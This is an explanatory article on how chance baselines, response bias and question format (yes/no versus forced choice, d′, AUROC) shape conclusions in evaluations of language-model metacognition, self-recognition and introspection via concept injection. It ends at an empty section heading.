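# How task framing and chance baselines change the conclusions of metacognition evaluations

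## What do metacognition evaluations measure, and what counts as chance?

Metacognition is a system's monitoring of its own knowledge, confidence or internal states. People use it when they notice they have forgotten a name or decide that an answer needs checking. Since about 2023, researchers have looked for similar abilities in large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. These abilities would be useful in practice. For example, a medical chatbot that can recognize when it can't answer a question can refer the case to a clinician instead of guessing. But the findings conflict. *Metacognition in LLMs* (Liu, Gani and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, lists some studies that found reflective abilities and others that found models far from having them.

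Two studies of whether models can recognise their own writing reached different conclusions. In *LLM Evaluators Recognize and Favor Their Own Generations*, Panickssery, Bowman and Feng (2024) showed models news summaries, in pairs or one at a time, and asked which ones they had written. GPT-4 told its own summaries from those of humans and two other models with 73.5% accuracy, and the researchers concluded that models have some ability to recognise their own writing. In *Know Thyself?*, Bai, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) showed ten newer models single texts and asked them to answer yes or no to whether they had written each one. Mean accuracy on 100-word texts was higher, at 82.1%, but they reported "a consistent failure in self-recognition".

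The higher score therefore indicated failure, because the two tests had different baselines. Picking one of two summaries at random succeeds half the time. In the yes/no test, only one text in ten came from the model under test, so a model that always answered "no" would have scored 90%. The studies also differed in task framing, which covers the wording of the question, the answer options, the response scale and what the model learns about the setting. Either difference can reverse a study's conclusion.

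### Four abilities, two tasks

Liu and colleagues point out that "metacognition" has no settled meaning in this literature. Their own usage also includes self-regulation, such as changing strategy halfway through a problem. Evaluations of monitoring measure at least four different abilities.

Many metacognition evaluations test a model's confidence in its answers. In *Measuring (some aspects of) the metacognition of AI*, Servajean and Servajean (2026) had GPT-5 and two other models decide whether a sentence was positive or negative in tone, then rate their confidence from one to five. Other evaluations test whether a model knows what it can answer. MetaMedQA, a medical benchmark that Liu and colleagues describe, contains malformed questions and questions about fictional concepts, and a model does well if it notices them. Self-recognition, the ability in the opening example, is the ability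 to tell one's own text from text by others. Some experiments ask models to report their internal states. In concept injection, for instance, the experimenter adds a vector representing a concept to the model's activations (the numbers the network computes as it processes text) and asks whether the model notices. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a related test, in which a model has to tell output it intended from output it did not.

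Only the reports of internal states involve introspection in the strict sense, which means reporting one's own states by accessing them rather than inferring them from outside evidence. The other abilities involve self-knowledge more broadly, meaning any correct information a model has about itself, which it can acquire without introspection. For example, a model may have learned from its training data that language models are bad at counting letters, and so correctly assign low confidence to its own letter counts. A good result on one ability is therefore weak evidence about another.

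Most confidence tests involve two tasks. The first-order task is to answer the question, and the second-order task is to judge that answer. Psychologists also call these type 1 and type 2 tasks. *Rescaling confidence* (2026) makes the same distinction for language models, between accuracy on a task and the ability to monitor that accuracy. A model that answers 95% of questions correctly but attaches the same confidence to every answer is excellent at the first-order task and useless at the second-order one. However, Servajean and Servajean stress that first-order sensitivity normally limits how much information is available for a confidence judgement.

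### The response table

A yes/no test of any ability sorts its trials into four cells. The cells' names come from signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to analyse how people detect faint sounds and lights.

| | Model answers "yes" | Model answers "no" |
|---|---|---|
| Positive case | Hit | Miss |
| Negative case | False alarm | Correct rejection |

In a self-recognition test, the positive cases are the model's own texts. In a concept-injection test, they are the trials with an injection, and in a test of what a model can answer, they are the questions it gets right. Confidence ratings can be scored the same way. *Metacognitive sensitivity and symptoms of mental disorder*, a review of research on human patients, treats high confidence in a correct answer as a hit and high confidence in a wrong answer as a false alarm.

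The hit rate H is the share of positive cases answered "yes". The false-alarm rate F is the share of negative cases answered "yes". Accuracy is simply the share of all trials in the two correct cells, and it depends on the base rate, the share of test cases that are positive. With 10 positive and 90 negative cases, answering "no" throughout gives 90% accuracy. Balanced accuracy removes this dependence by averaging the accuracy on each class:

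balanced accuracy = [H + (1 − F)] / 2

The model that always answers "no" now gets (0 + 1)/2, or 50%. *Self-Generated Text Recognition* (St. Amand, Canavan and colleagues, 2026) scores its single-text tests this way so that a model that claims nearly every text as its own, or almost none, scores about the same as one that guesses.

Balanced accuracy can still hide differences between models. For example, two models might each be tested on 100 positive and 100 negative cases. Model A answers "yes" to 20 of the positive cases and none of the negative ones, while Model B answers "yes" to 60 of the positive cases and 40 of the negative ones. A has 20 + 100 correct answers and B has 60 + 60, so both have an accuracy of 60%, which is also their balanced accuracy because the classes are equal in size. Yet every "yes" from A is right, while two in five from B are wrong, so it would be odd to call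 the models equally good at telling the cases apart.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory separates what accuracy runs together. Suppose each case produces some amount of internal evidence for "yes". The amounts vary from case to case, following one bell curve for negative cases and another, further to the right, for positive cases. The observer answers "yes" whenever the evidence passes a threshold. Two numbers then describe performance. Sensitivity, written d′ ("d-prime"), is the distance between the centres of the curves in standard deviations. The criterion, c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

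d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −½ [z(H) + z(F)]

Here z converts a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(50%) = 0 and z(84%) is about 1. A d′ of zero means that the answers do not separate the classes at all. The value of c measures response bias, a general tendency towards one answer. A positive c means the observer leans towards "no", which *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) calls conservative, and a negative c means the observer leans towards "yes".

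Model A's false-alarm rate is 0, and z(0) is minus infinity. The usual correction adds 0.5 to each response count and 1 to each number of trials. *A Novel Dynamic Morphed Stimuli Set*, a study of how people perceive faces, uses the same correction. A's hit rate becomes 20.5/101 and its false-alarm rate 0.5/101, with z values of −0.83 and −2.58.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Hit rate | 20% | 60% |
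| False-alarm rate | 0% | 40% |
| Accuracy and balanced accuracy | 60% | 60% |
| d′ (corrected) | 1.75 | 0.50 |
| c (corrected) | 1.7 | 0.0 |

On this measure, A separates the cases far better than B, but an overly cautious threshold keeps most of that ability from showing in its score. With the same sensitivity and a neutral threshold, A would score about 81%. B's threshold is already neutral, so 60% is the best it can score at its current sensitivity. This is why *Perception of Arm Position in Three-Dimensional Space*, an experiment on people's sense of where their hand is, relies on d′ and reports balanced accuracy only for comparison.

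But A's d′ of 1.75 is an imprecise estimate. A single false alarm would have lowered it to 1.34. Ten times as many trials with the same raw rates would have raised it to 2.45, because the corrected false-alarm rate would be much smaller. An empty cell means that the test was too short, or the model too cautious, to estimate d′ precisely. Hit rates at the ceiling cause the same problem. *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models* (2026) reports this in an experiment on whether models can tell what they imagined from what they were shown. Both d′ and c depended only on the false-alarm rate, so neither could separate sensitivity from bias.

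The formula also assumes that the two bell curves are equally wide, which is called the equal-variance assumption. Miyoshi, Rahnev and Lau (2026), in *Correcting for unequal variance in signal detection models using response time*, examined 11 datasets on people detecting faint images and found that evidence typically varied about one and a half times as much on positive trials as on negative ones. d′ then overestimates the sensitivity of cautious observers and underestimates that of liberal ones. In their illustration, an observer with a true sensitivity of 1.18 gets a d′ of 1.33 with a strict threshold and 0.67 with a lax one.

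The spread may be even more unequal in language models. *LLMs as Signal Detectors* (Cacioli, 2026) compared the probabilities that three small models gave to their correct and incorrect answers. The spread was unequal in all 42 conditions, with the probabilities for correct answers varying roughly 1.2 to 1.9 times as much as those for incorrect ones. With this kind of unequal spread, d′ overstates the sensitivity of cautious responders such as Model A. The corrected measure, d_a, divides the distance between the curves by their root-mean-square width. If A's positive cases vary 1.5 times as much as its negative ones, its sensitivity falls from 1.75 to about 1.05. If they vary 1.9 times as much, it falls to about 0.64, while B stays close to 0.5 throughout. A remains ahead, but at the higher ratio its lead shrinks from more than three to one to about four to three. Determining which of these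 estimates is right requires graded answers or several runs with different thresholds, because one hit rate and one false-alarm rate are not enough.

Sensitivity (d′) and the criterion (c) are separate in signal detection theory, but whether a prompt can shift the criterion without changing sensitivity has to be checked in each model. Servajean and Servajean told their models that one of the two possible answers carried a high risk if wrong. In all three tasks, GPT-5's criterion moved from below −0.6 to above 0.6 when the warning switched from one answer to the other. Across the three models they tested, d′ changed by a clear and meaningful amount in only four of 27 comparisons. In Cacioli's tests of smaller models, instructions to answer cautiously barely moved the criterion and lowered sensitivity.

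### Graded answers and AUROC

A yes/no answer discards information if the model can also give a degree of confidence. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, uses that information without fixing a threshold. The curve plots the hit rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves from strict to lax. The area under it is the probability that a randomly chosen positive case received a higher rating than a randomly chosen negative one, with ties counting half. When the ratings express confidence in answers, this is the probability that a correct answer received higher confidence than a wrong one. A value of 0.5 means that the ratings carry no information, and 1 means a perfect ordering.

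*Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) shows how far the two kinds of answer can diverge. Laubrock gave four commercial models short German chat messages, some by students and some by GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4.6, and asked whether a human or an AI had written each. Claude Opus 4.6 labelled at most 14% of its own messages as AI-written under any of five prompts. By that measure it appears to recognise almost none of them, but its confidence ratings ranked the messages correctly well above chance, with an AUROC between 0.69 and 0.90 depending on the prompt, so much of the failure came from its threshold for labelling a message as AI-written.

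For the smallest model, GPT-5.4-mini, AUROC was between 0.20 and 0.34. A bias towards answering "human" cannot explain this because, as Laubrock explains, it shifts the threshold for all texts equally and cannot make human texts look more like AI than AI texts do. A score reliably below chance means that the model is detecting a real difference between the classes but scoring them in reverse.

AUROC also does not measure calibration, the agreement between stated confidence and the share of answers that are correct. Servajean and Servajean imagine someone who gives 100% confidence to every correct answer and 99% to every wrong one. This person is very overconfident but has an AUROC of 1, because the ordering is perfect. *How to measure metacognition*, a guide written for human psychology, likewise begins by separating metacognitive sensitivity from metacognitive bias.

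### How the format sets the chance level

If a test offers m options, with one correct and all equally likely to be, random guessing scores 1/m, which is 50% for a pair and 10% for a list of ten. For a yes/no test scored by accuracy, the baseline is the share of the larger class, because always giving that class's answer achieves it. This is 50% when the classes are equal and 90% when one case in ten is positive.

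However, two formats with the same chance level can differ in difficulty. In a single-item test, under the equal-variance assumption, an unbiased observer's threshold lies halfway between the curves, d′/2 from each centre. The probability of a correct answer is therefore Φ(d′/2), where Φ, the inverse of z, converts a position on the bell curve into a proportion. For an observer with d′ = 1, this is Φ(0.5), or 69%.

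If the same observer sees two items, one positive and one negative, and has to say which is positive, the sensible rule is to pick the item with more evidence. The positive item's evidence minus the negative item's has a mean of d′ and a standard deviation of √2, because the two variances of 1 add. The observer is right whenever this difference is positive, which happens with probability Φ(d′/√2). When d′ is 1, this is Φ(0.71), or 76%. Lesmes, Lu and colleagues (2015), in *Developing Bayesian adaptive methods for estimating sensitivity thresholds*, give the same figure for people who have to say which of two intervals contained a signal.

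So the observer gains seven points without getting better at the task, because a pair contains two pieces of evidence and a single item contains one. The same calculation applies to longer lists if the wrong options are all equally different from the right one and their evidence is independent.

| Format | Chance | Score at d′ = 1, no bias |
|---|---|---|
| Yes/no, equal classes | 50% | 69% |
| One of two | 50% | 76% |
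| One of four | 25% | 55% |
| One of ten | 10% | 34% |

All four scores describe the same ability. A pairwise score of 73.5% implies a d′ of about 0.89, and an observer with that sensitivity would score 67% on single items. Panickssery and colleagues found that every model scored lower on single summaries than on pairs, and St. Amand and colleagues also found higher median accuracy with pairs. Some drop of this kind is expected even if a model's ability has not changed.

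Bias widens the gap further. Models A and B both scored 60% on single items. On pairs, where a reluctance to answer "yes" has no effect, the equal-variance formula predicts 89% for A and 64% for B. If positive cases vary 1.9 times as much as negative ones, the predictions are 67% and 63%. *A Generalized ideal observer model for decoding sensory neural responses* explains that an ideal observer's accuracy on pairs equals the area under the ROC curve (AUROC) for single items.

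A forced choice, in which the model must pick one of several options, has its own form of bias, because an observer can favour the first option whatever it contains. Lesmes and colleagues show that such a preference inflates the score when the target is in the favoured position and lowers it otherwise. The preference can be strong in language models. When Panickssery and colleagues swapped the order of two summaries, GPT-4 reversed its choice 25% of the time, GPT-3.5 58% and Llama 2 89%. If every pair is presented in both orders, a model that always picks the first option scores exactly 50%, but this does not recover the sensitivity that the preference masked.

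Suppose the classes are unequal, with one item in ten positive, and the observer again has d′ = 1. With a neutral threshold it scores 69%, far below the 90% it would get by always answering "no". With the best possible threshold, which means answering "yes" to fewer than one case in a hundred, it scores 90.1%. An ability that would produce 76% on pairs therefore raises accuracy here by at most a tenth of a percentage point over always answering "no". A model that scores below 90% on such a test has failed to use the base rate, but it may still be able to tell the cases apart.

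### Three baselines

"Above chance" can therefore refer to different comparisons. The most familiar is with random guessing, but when classes are unequal, the score from random guessing depends on how often the guesser says "yes". In a test with one positive case in ten, a coin-flipper scores 50%, while a guesser who says "yes" to a random tenth of the cases scores 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9, or 82%. Bai and colleagues measured almost exactly that mean on their shorter texts, though individual models ranged from 47.9% to 90%, so they clearly did not all guess in this way. Because of sampling error, random guessing on 200 balanced trials scores between about 43% and 57% in 95% of tests, so the 60% scored by models A and B is better than guessing, but 55% would not have been.

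A trivial strategy is a rule that ignores the case, such as always answering "no", always choosing the first option or always stating 80% confidence. The relevant baseline is the score of the best such rule on the measure in use. For plain accuracy, this can be far above random guessing, as the 90% figure shows. The main argument for using balanced accuracy, d′ or AUROC is that no trivial strategy does better than guessing on them. Calibration measures are easier to satisfy with a trivial strategy. A model that is right 80% of the time and always states 80% confidence is perfectly calibrated on average, even though it has not distinguished any answer from any other. If a model scores above the best trivial strategy by more than sampling error, this shows that its answers depend on the cases.

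The most demanding baseline is a competent outside observer, a person or program that has the same evidence as the model but no access to its internal states. If the observer does equally well, the test gives no evidence that the model has privileged access, meaning information about itself that such an observer would lack. A weak observer would make the baseline easy to beat. In Laubrock's authorship task, for instance, simple classifiers that used short word sequences separated human from AI texts well. A model that did equally well there might be judging the style of the text, as anyone could.

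The right baseline depends on what the evaluation is for. Servajean and Servajean test only whether confidence ratings predict correct answers, and make no claim about whether their models really monitor themselves. That is enough for a doctor deciding which of a chatbot's answers to double-check, even if an outsider could have predicted the errors too. Someone who wants to learn about a model's internal states by asking the model also needs to show that its reports are more accurate than an outsider's predictions.

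## Why do yes/no and which-one tests of introspection disagree?

Reports of internal states, such as a chatbot saying it was thinking about the sea, are hard to score because there is usually nothing to check them against. In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Jack Lindsey of Anthropic addressed this problem with concept injection, in which the experimenter chooses the concept, so every trial has a known correct answer. Other researchers have since used the procedure to ask models either whether they detect an injection or which of several sentences received it. Results on the two questions can differ sharply. In one small model, Llama 3.1 8B, apparent success on the first question turned out to be an artefact, but the model answered the second correctly nearly nine times in ten.

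### How concept injection works

A language model splits text into tokens (words or parts of words) and passes them through a stack of layers. Each token has a long list of numbers, the residual stream, which every layer reads and adds to. A concept vector is a list of the same length that represents one idea. To build the vector for "oceans", Lindsey gave the model the prompt "Tell me about oceans", recorded the residual stream on the last token before the reply, and subtracted the average for the same prompt with other words in place of "oceans". This leaves mostly what is specific to oceans. For some concepts, Lindsey instead used a contrasting pair, such as a message in capitals and one in ordinary type.

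The experimenter multiplies the vector by a chosen strength and adds it to the residual stream at a chosen layer. If the injection is too weak, the model does not react, and if it is too strong, the model produces garbled text. Claude Opus 4.1 did best at strengths of 2 and 4, when the vector was added about two thirds of the way through its layers.

In the prompt, the user claims to be a researcher who can inject "thoughts" into the model's mind and will do so on half the trials. The experimenter fills in "Ok." as the model's reply, and the user then asks whether the model detects an injected thought and, if so, what it is about. The injection starts just before this question and lasts until the end of the answer. Another model, Claude Sonnet 4, grades the answer. A successful answer is coherent, claims to detect a thought and names the right concept. The claim must not come after the name,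 because a model that first says "oceans" and then remarks on how strange that was could have learned of the injection by reading its own words.

At the best layer and strength, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of trials. In 100 trials without an injection, the ordinary Claude models raised no false alarms. Model A, the cautious observer in the previous section, had the same scores, but success here also requires the right word. Some Claude variants that Anthropic had trained to avoid refusals often raised false alarms. Base models, which have only been pretrained on large amounts of text, raised false alarms at least as often as they succeeded.

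Lindsey sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The model's report must be accurate, it must depend causally on the state it describes, and that dependence must not run through text the model has already produced. Fourth, the model must represent the fact that it is in the state. If injecting the concept "love" makes a model complete "I am thinking about" with "love", the model may have produced the word without registering the state. Lindsey chose a yes/no question to test the fourth condition. The concept "love" does not contain the answer "yes", so on this reasoning a model that says "yes" with an injection and "no" without one must have registered something unusual.

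The reasoning fails if injections make "yes" more likely whatever the question. Lindsey therefore injected the same vectors while asking unrelated questions that the model normally answers with "no", and found no increase in affirmative answers. Random vectors had to be larger than concept vectors to have any effect, and even then the model detected them on only 9 of 100 trials. The vector might also make the model more likely to talk about the concept, and claiming a detection may simply be the easiest way to do so. To test this, Lindsey changed the last line of the prompt so that a model that detected nothing could talk about any concept. Opus 4.1 still detected the injection on 18% of 50 trials.

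### Does an injection just make "yes" more likely?

In an ordinary yes/no test, the false-alarm rate is a fair measure of bias because the observer leans towards "yes" equally on positive and negative trials. Concept injection breaks this assumption because the experimenter makes a trial positive by disturbing the model's activations, and the disturbance may itself move the criterion. A model could then have no false alarms on undisturbed trials, a respectable hit rate and a high d′, and still be unable to tell whether anything had happened to it. To check for this, the experimenter has to ask control questions during the injection whose correct answer is known to be "no".

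Godet (2025), in *Introspection or confusion?*, asked Mistral Small, a model with 22 billion parameters, and several smaller models whether they detected an injected thought. Without an injection, Mistral Small always answered "No". With one, it sometimes answered "Yes", and injecting random vectors had a similar effect. But it also began to answer "Yes" when asked whether it believed that 1+1=3.

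Godet compared logits as well as answers. A logit is the score a model gives each possible next token before it converts the scores into probabilities. The logit for "Yes" minus the logit for "No" shows how far the model leans either way, even when its answer stays the same. As Godet strengthened the injection, this difference followed much the same pattern for both questions. At a strength of about 6, it had crossed zero for the question about injected thoughts but not for the sum, so Mistral answered "Yes" to the first and "No" to the second. Someone who counted only the answers could mistake this for introspection.

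Suppose that without an injection the difference is −5 for the detection question and −12 for "Is the Earth flat?", and that an injection adds 6 to both. The detection question moves to +1, and the probability of "Yes" rises from under 1% to 73%. The question about the Earth moves to −6, where the probability of "Yes" is only 0.2%. The injection shifted both differences equally, but a count of answers would show a large effect on detection and none on the control question. *Introspection or entropy?* (Sridharan, 2026) makes this criticism of Lindsey's control, which counted affirmative answers.

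The clearest case of yes-bias is Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. Hahami, Jain and Sinha (2025) first reported experiments on it in *Feeling the Strength but Not the Source*, which they heavily revised in March 2026 and retitled *Detecting the disturbance*. In the revised version, detection reached 97.3% for injections at layer 0, the first layer. This figure is adjusted for the model's baseline lean of 3.96 logits towards "No", so it is not the share of trials on which the model answered "Yes". *Detecting the disturbance* also tested control questions whose true answer was "no". Injections shifted the answers to both kinds of question by almost the same amount, 3.19 and 3.22 logits, and the two shifts had a correlation of 0.999 across settings, so the shift on the control questions predicted the model's "detections" almost perfectly.

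This pattern can also arise without a push towards "yes". Sridharan tested 14 openly available models with 50 concepts and compared how far injections moved answers to the detection question and to factual questions such as the one about the Earth. The average difference was 0.013 logits, indistinguishable from zero, but the models varied widely. In Qwen-1.7B, injections moved the detection answer 4.14 logits further than the factual answers, and in Qwen-32B they moved it 2.83 logits less.

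The size of a shift depended largely on how firmly the model had answered before the injection. Confident "no" answers moved far towards "yes", while answers with a yes–no difference near zero moved little. Sridharan suggests that an injection raises the entropy of the model's output, flattening its preferences and pulling every yes–no difference towards zero. Godet had suggested something similar. To test the idea, Sridharan reversed the questions. A push towards "yes" should make a model more certain that the Earth is round, whereas flattening should make it less certain. Certainty fell in several models, including Qwen-8B and Gemma-27B, which is consistent with flattening. But injections strengthened Gemma-1B's "yes" answers and made Qwen-14B more inclined to say that nobody had injected anything. Sridharan still found the pull towards zero when comparing individual questions across models,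 but calls the reversed experiment noisy.

Neither explanation covers every model and concept. A commenter on *Introspection or confusion?* repeated the comparison on two Gemma 2 models, using vectors built with Lindsey's method, and found both patterns. The detection question separated clearly from the control with the vector for "sandwich", but much less clearly with the one for "water". The larger model, with 27 billion parameters, gave more examples of separation. The commenter gave individual graphs but no count of how many concepts showed each pattern.

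### Asking where instead of whether

Godet's other experiment, *Introspection via localization* (2025), removes the yes/no decision. Godet showed models five numbered sentences, such as "The dog barks loudly", injected a vector into every token of one sentence, and asked where the injected thought was. Godet also wrote the beginning of the model's reply, which said that it had detected the injected thought and ended with the word "SENTENCE", so the model only had to supply a number.

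Chance on this test is 20%. Models with about a billion parameters or more beat it, and accuracy rose with size. Gemma 3 27B was right 98% of the time when Godet injected at the 18th of its 62 layers. This is the best result from a search over all the layers and is based on 50 predictions, but guessing would almost never get 49 out of 50 right, even in 62 attempts.

Hahami and colleagues used ten sentences in their revised version. Llama 3.1 8B, whose yes/no detections had closely matched its answers to the control questions, picked the right sentence up to 88% of the time, where chance is 10%. It also picked the stronger of two injections 83% of the time, where chance is 50%. Although these percentages are similar, the previous section's formulas give a d′ of about 2.9 for location and 1.35 for strength.

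A bias towards "yes" cannot produce these scores. The answer is a number, and an injection that adds the same amount to every number's logit leaves their order unchanged. Flattening cannot produce them either, because it makes the choice among the numbers more random, which pulls the score towards chance.

A model may still favour particular numbers, and both experiments control for this by moving the injection through every position. A model that always answers "3" would be right exactly once in five predictions, because Godet injected the same vector into each of the same five sentences in turn. The result is the same if the vector causes the preference, for instance because the vector for "trumpets" makes "3" more likely. Any rule that ignores the location of the injection averages 20%. A score of 98% therefore means that the model's answer depends on where the injection was.

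Godet draws a stronger conclusion, that only true introspection can lead to above-chance accuracy. That doesn't follow, because the position of the injection could affect the answer without any self-monitoring.

### Two versions of one paper

The two versions of the paper by Hahami and colleagues seem to contradict each other, but their multiple-choice tests were about different things. In the first version, the options were concepts, and the researchers reported that Llama 3.1 8B matched Claude's 20% on Lindsey's test but did badly on the multiple-choice questions. In the second, the options were sentences, and the researchers rejected yes/no detection but accepted the multiple-choice test as evidence of partial introspection.

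| Version | What the model had to report | Reported chance level | Best score |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Whether there was an injection, and of which concept | 0% | 20% |
| First | Which of ten concepts | 10% | 18% |
| First | Which of two concepts | 50% | 56% |
| First | Whether there was an injection of a named concept | 50% | 60% |
| First | Strength of the injection, on a four-step scale | 25% | 70% |
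| Revised | Which of ten sentences | 10% | 88% |
| Revised | Which of two injections was stronger | 50% | 83% |

If the model registers a disturbance and its location but not its content, it would fail the concept questions and pass the sentence question, and the two versions would be compatible. The layers also differed. The first version injected only at layers 9, 12, 15 and 18 of the model's 32, while the localisation successes came from early layers.

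Several chance levels in the first version also do not fit their tasks. Every trial in its list of settings included an injection. When the model chose between a statement that the researcher had injected a certain concept and a statement that the researcher had not, the first statement was always true. A model that always chose it would have scored 100%, so the 60% does not show whether Llama can tell trials with an injection from trials without one.

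The strength result has the same weakness. The 70% comes from a single setting, strength 9, where the correct label was always "moderate", so a model that always gave this label would have scored 100%. Llama scored 18% across all settings, below random guessing. The researchers called the 70% surprising and contrasted it with the failures on the other tasks, but it is no better supported than those failures. The revised test, in which the model compares two injections, does not reward a fixed label in this way.

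However, the concept questions may have been scored too harshly. Their prompt demanded a single letter, but the answer also had to pass a coherence check for whether it described the model's thoughts or mental states, which a bare letter could easily fail. Across all settings, the success rate on the two-concept test was 24%, about half of what random guessing would score on accuracy alone, so part of the reported collapse may come from the grading. The results for the best settings also come from very few trials, because the first version used only ten concepts.

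### Finding the odd sentence

The model may not need to monitor its own processing to produce the localisation results. In the early layers, the residual stream still mostly represents the words themselves, so adding a vector there is much like altering the text. The later layers receive a sentence about a dog with something unrelated mixed in, and they have no access to the unaltered version. The model might then find the altered sentence by noticing which one looks wrong.

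The dependence on injection depth fits this explanation. In the revised experiments by Hahami and colleagues, localisation worked only for injections in early layers. Godet also found that Gemma succeeded with early injections, and noted that Claude, by contrast, did best with injections about two thirds of the way through its layers. Godet suggested that large and small models might differ, or that locating a thought might differ from reporting that one has detected it.

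*A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (Rubin, Timmel and colleagues, 2026) measured the drop in a larger model, OLMo 3 32B, using nine sentences. With injections four times as large as a typical activation, the finished base model chose the right sentence 89.6% of the time when the injection was at layer 0, but 37.7% of the time when it was at layer 6 of 64. The lower figure is still more than three times the chance level of 11.1%, so the ability weakens quickly with depth in this model but does not vanish at once.

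The researchers also trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that predicts the altered sentence from the model's activations just before the model answers. Very early in the model's training, after 8.4 billion tokens, the probe was right 98.3% of the time, while the model's own answers were at chance. On an untrained network with random weights, the probe was right 37.2% of the time, compared with 11.3% when the researchers shuffled the labels. In a separate test on random networks, a trace of the injection was still detectable after 256 tokens of further text.

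The information about location is therefore present before a model has learned to say anything or to monitor itself. Training teaches the model to report it. Rubin and colleagues caution that the model may not use the same features as their probe, and that their results do not rule out introspection. But the results do show that localisation is less demanding than it first appears, because the location is easy to extract.

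Readers of *Introspection via localization* suggested keeping the injection and changing the question. One worried that an injection might tag a sentence, so that the model would name that sentence whatever the question. Godet reran the experiment with the question "Which sentence do you prefer?" and the model's accuracy at picking the injected sentence fell to chance. This rules out a tag that works for every question.

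Another reader ran controls on Qwen 2.5 14B and found that the model picked out the injected sentence at least as well when asked about abstractness as when asked the introspection question. The reader tried this because Godet had built the vectors from pairs of specific and generic words, such as "dog" and "animal", so adding a vector might make any sentence seem more abstract. Godet replied that the result confirmed some introspective awareness, since it would make sense for the model to perceive an injected thought as "more abstract" or as standing out.

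The reply concedes much of the objection. If an injection makes a sentence seem more abstract, the model can answer both questions by reading the sentences, and its success on the introspection question needs no separate explanation. Godet counts sensitivity to internal activations as introspection, but by that standard ordinary reading would qualify, because it also consists of activations. Localisation does well on the first three of Lindsey's conditions. The answers are accurate, they depend on the injection, and they come from a single step, before the model has written anything it could learn from. But the test provides no evidence for the fourth, that the model represents the altered state as its own. A stricter test would include trials in which the text itself is strange, so that the model has to tell an odd prompt from an odd internal state. A later section discusses a three-option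 test of this kind.

### Detection without identification

If models register a disturbance but not its content, their answers should not depend on which concept the experimenter injects. Sridharan tested this by asking models whether they detected a thought about one concept, such as oceans, while injecting either that concept or a very different one, such as masquerades. A model that could identify the injected concept would lean further towards "yes" when the two matched. None of the 14 models showed a significant difference between matched and mismatched trials.

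Models do sometimes name the right concept in Lindsey's test, which Sridharan attributes to "concept leakage". The injection continues while the model writes its answer, so once the model has written that it detects a thought about something, the injected vector makes the word for the concept more likely to come next. If this is right, the model names the concept because the injection affects its choice of words, without recognizing the concept internally.

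Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, who had published their own injection experiments earlier in 2026, objected in the comments on the post. In their experiments, the injection ends before the model starts to answer, so leakage during writing can't explain why the model can still identify the concept to some extent. They also attributed much of the noise in Sridharan's logits to the injection continuing while the model answers.

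Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, compared the two procedures directly, using 821 concepts and two of the largest openly available models, Qwen3-235B and Llama 3.1 405B. When they stopped the injection before Qwen answered, its detection rate hardly changed. Qwen mentioned the right concept much less often for injections in later layers, but not for those in earlier layers. So leakage appears to explain much of the naming at later layers, while something else must explain it at earlier ones. Discussing the experiments by Pearson-Vogel and colleagues, Lederman and Mahowald accept that traces of an injection outlast it, but argue that a trace can make a word more probable without the model recognising it as a thought.

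In Lederman and Mahowald's main experiment, the models detected injected concepts much more often than they identified them. At the best layer for each measure, Qwen reported a detection in 53.9% of its coherent answers and named the right concept in 13.9%, compared with 31.7% and 12.9% for Llama. Qwen raised no false alarms in 30 trials, and Llama raised none in 50. "Apple" was the most common wrong guess for both models, making up 74.8% of Qwen's 4,733 wrong guesses and 21.3% of Llama's. Qwen's wrong guesses came about 12 words into its answer, while correct ones could take more than 40. Lederman and Mahowald infer that the models detect something unusual and then fill in a default word, unless the injection is strong enough to displace it.

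The apples are good evidence that the models often guess. Lederman and Mahowald also argue that wrong guesses would resemble the injected concept if the models could read its content, but their grading weakens this point. They told the grading model to accept any answer in the same semantic neighbourhood, such as "cold" for "snow", so near misses counted as correct and only unrelated words counted as wrong. This leniency also makes the low identification rates more telling, since the models were still right in at most about one answer in seven.

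Their controls for yes-bias were more thorough than earlier ones. They first injected concepts while asking 20 plain questions with an obvious answer of "no" and, like Lindsey, found little bias, although Qwen answered "yes" 22.7% of the time when asked whether it had a special interest in fruits. They then wrote control questions in the same form as the detection prompt, with a researcher's introduction and a promise that half the trials would be genuine. "Yes" answers became much more common. With injections at layer 30 and a strength of 6, Qwen claimed 29% of the time to feel that it had hands, and agreed 16.3% of the time that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow's mind.

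In the layers where these controls were run, models detected injected thoughts more often than they made any of the false claims. The evidence for introspection there is the difference between the two rates, which is considerably smaller than the raw detection rate. In other layers there was sometimes no difference. Lederman and Mahowald showed models a conversation with another model and asked whether a researcher had injected a thought into that other model. Nothing in the conversation indicated an answer, but at many layers the models said "yes" about as often as they did about themselves. In an earlier version of the paper, Lederman and Mahowald interpreted the gap at other layers as a sign of direct access to internal states. They became less confident of this after finding that the length of the prompt could explain the gap.

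They also have some evidence against both a general push towards "yes" and Sridharan's flattening. They used a method that reads off a model's provisional answer at each layer to examine trials on which the models denied an injection. In the middle layers, the injection had often raised the odds of "yes" over "no" by a factor of 10 to 1,000. On the plain control questions, injections lowered those odds, whereas a general push or flattening would have raised them. The comparison would be more convincing with the questions about hands and cows, because the plain control questions had shown little bias in the first place.

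A failed replication shows how much results depend on the injection layer. *Emergent introspection does not replicate on Llama 3.1 405B* (2026) tested the same Llama model with two concepts, injected at layer 84 of 126 to match the relative depth that worked best in Claude. Lederman and Mahowald got their best Llama results at layer 30. They found detection in only 4.3% of coherent answers at layer 70 and correct naming in 0.7% at layer 80. A test at layer 84 was therefore unlikely to succeed, and its failure is weak evidence about other layers.

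Yes/no detection and localisation also seem to emerge at different stages of training. Macar, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness*, report that detection comes from post-training, the stage that turns a base model into an assistant. They also found no false alarms across a range of prompts and argue that no single linear confound explains detection. The absence of false alarms does not answer the yes-bias objection, but the training result agrees with Lindsey's finding that base models had no net success. Localisation does not need post-training, since the OLMo model that found the altered sentence 89.6% of the time in Rubin and colleagues' experiments was a base model.

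## How much does the wording of the question change the result?

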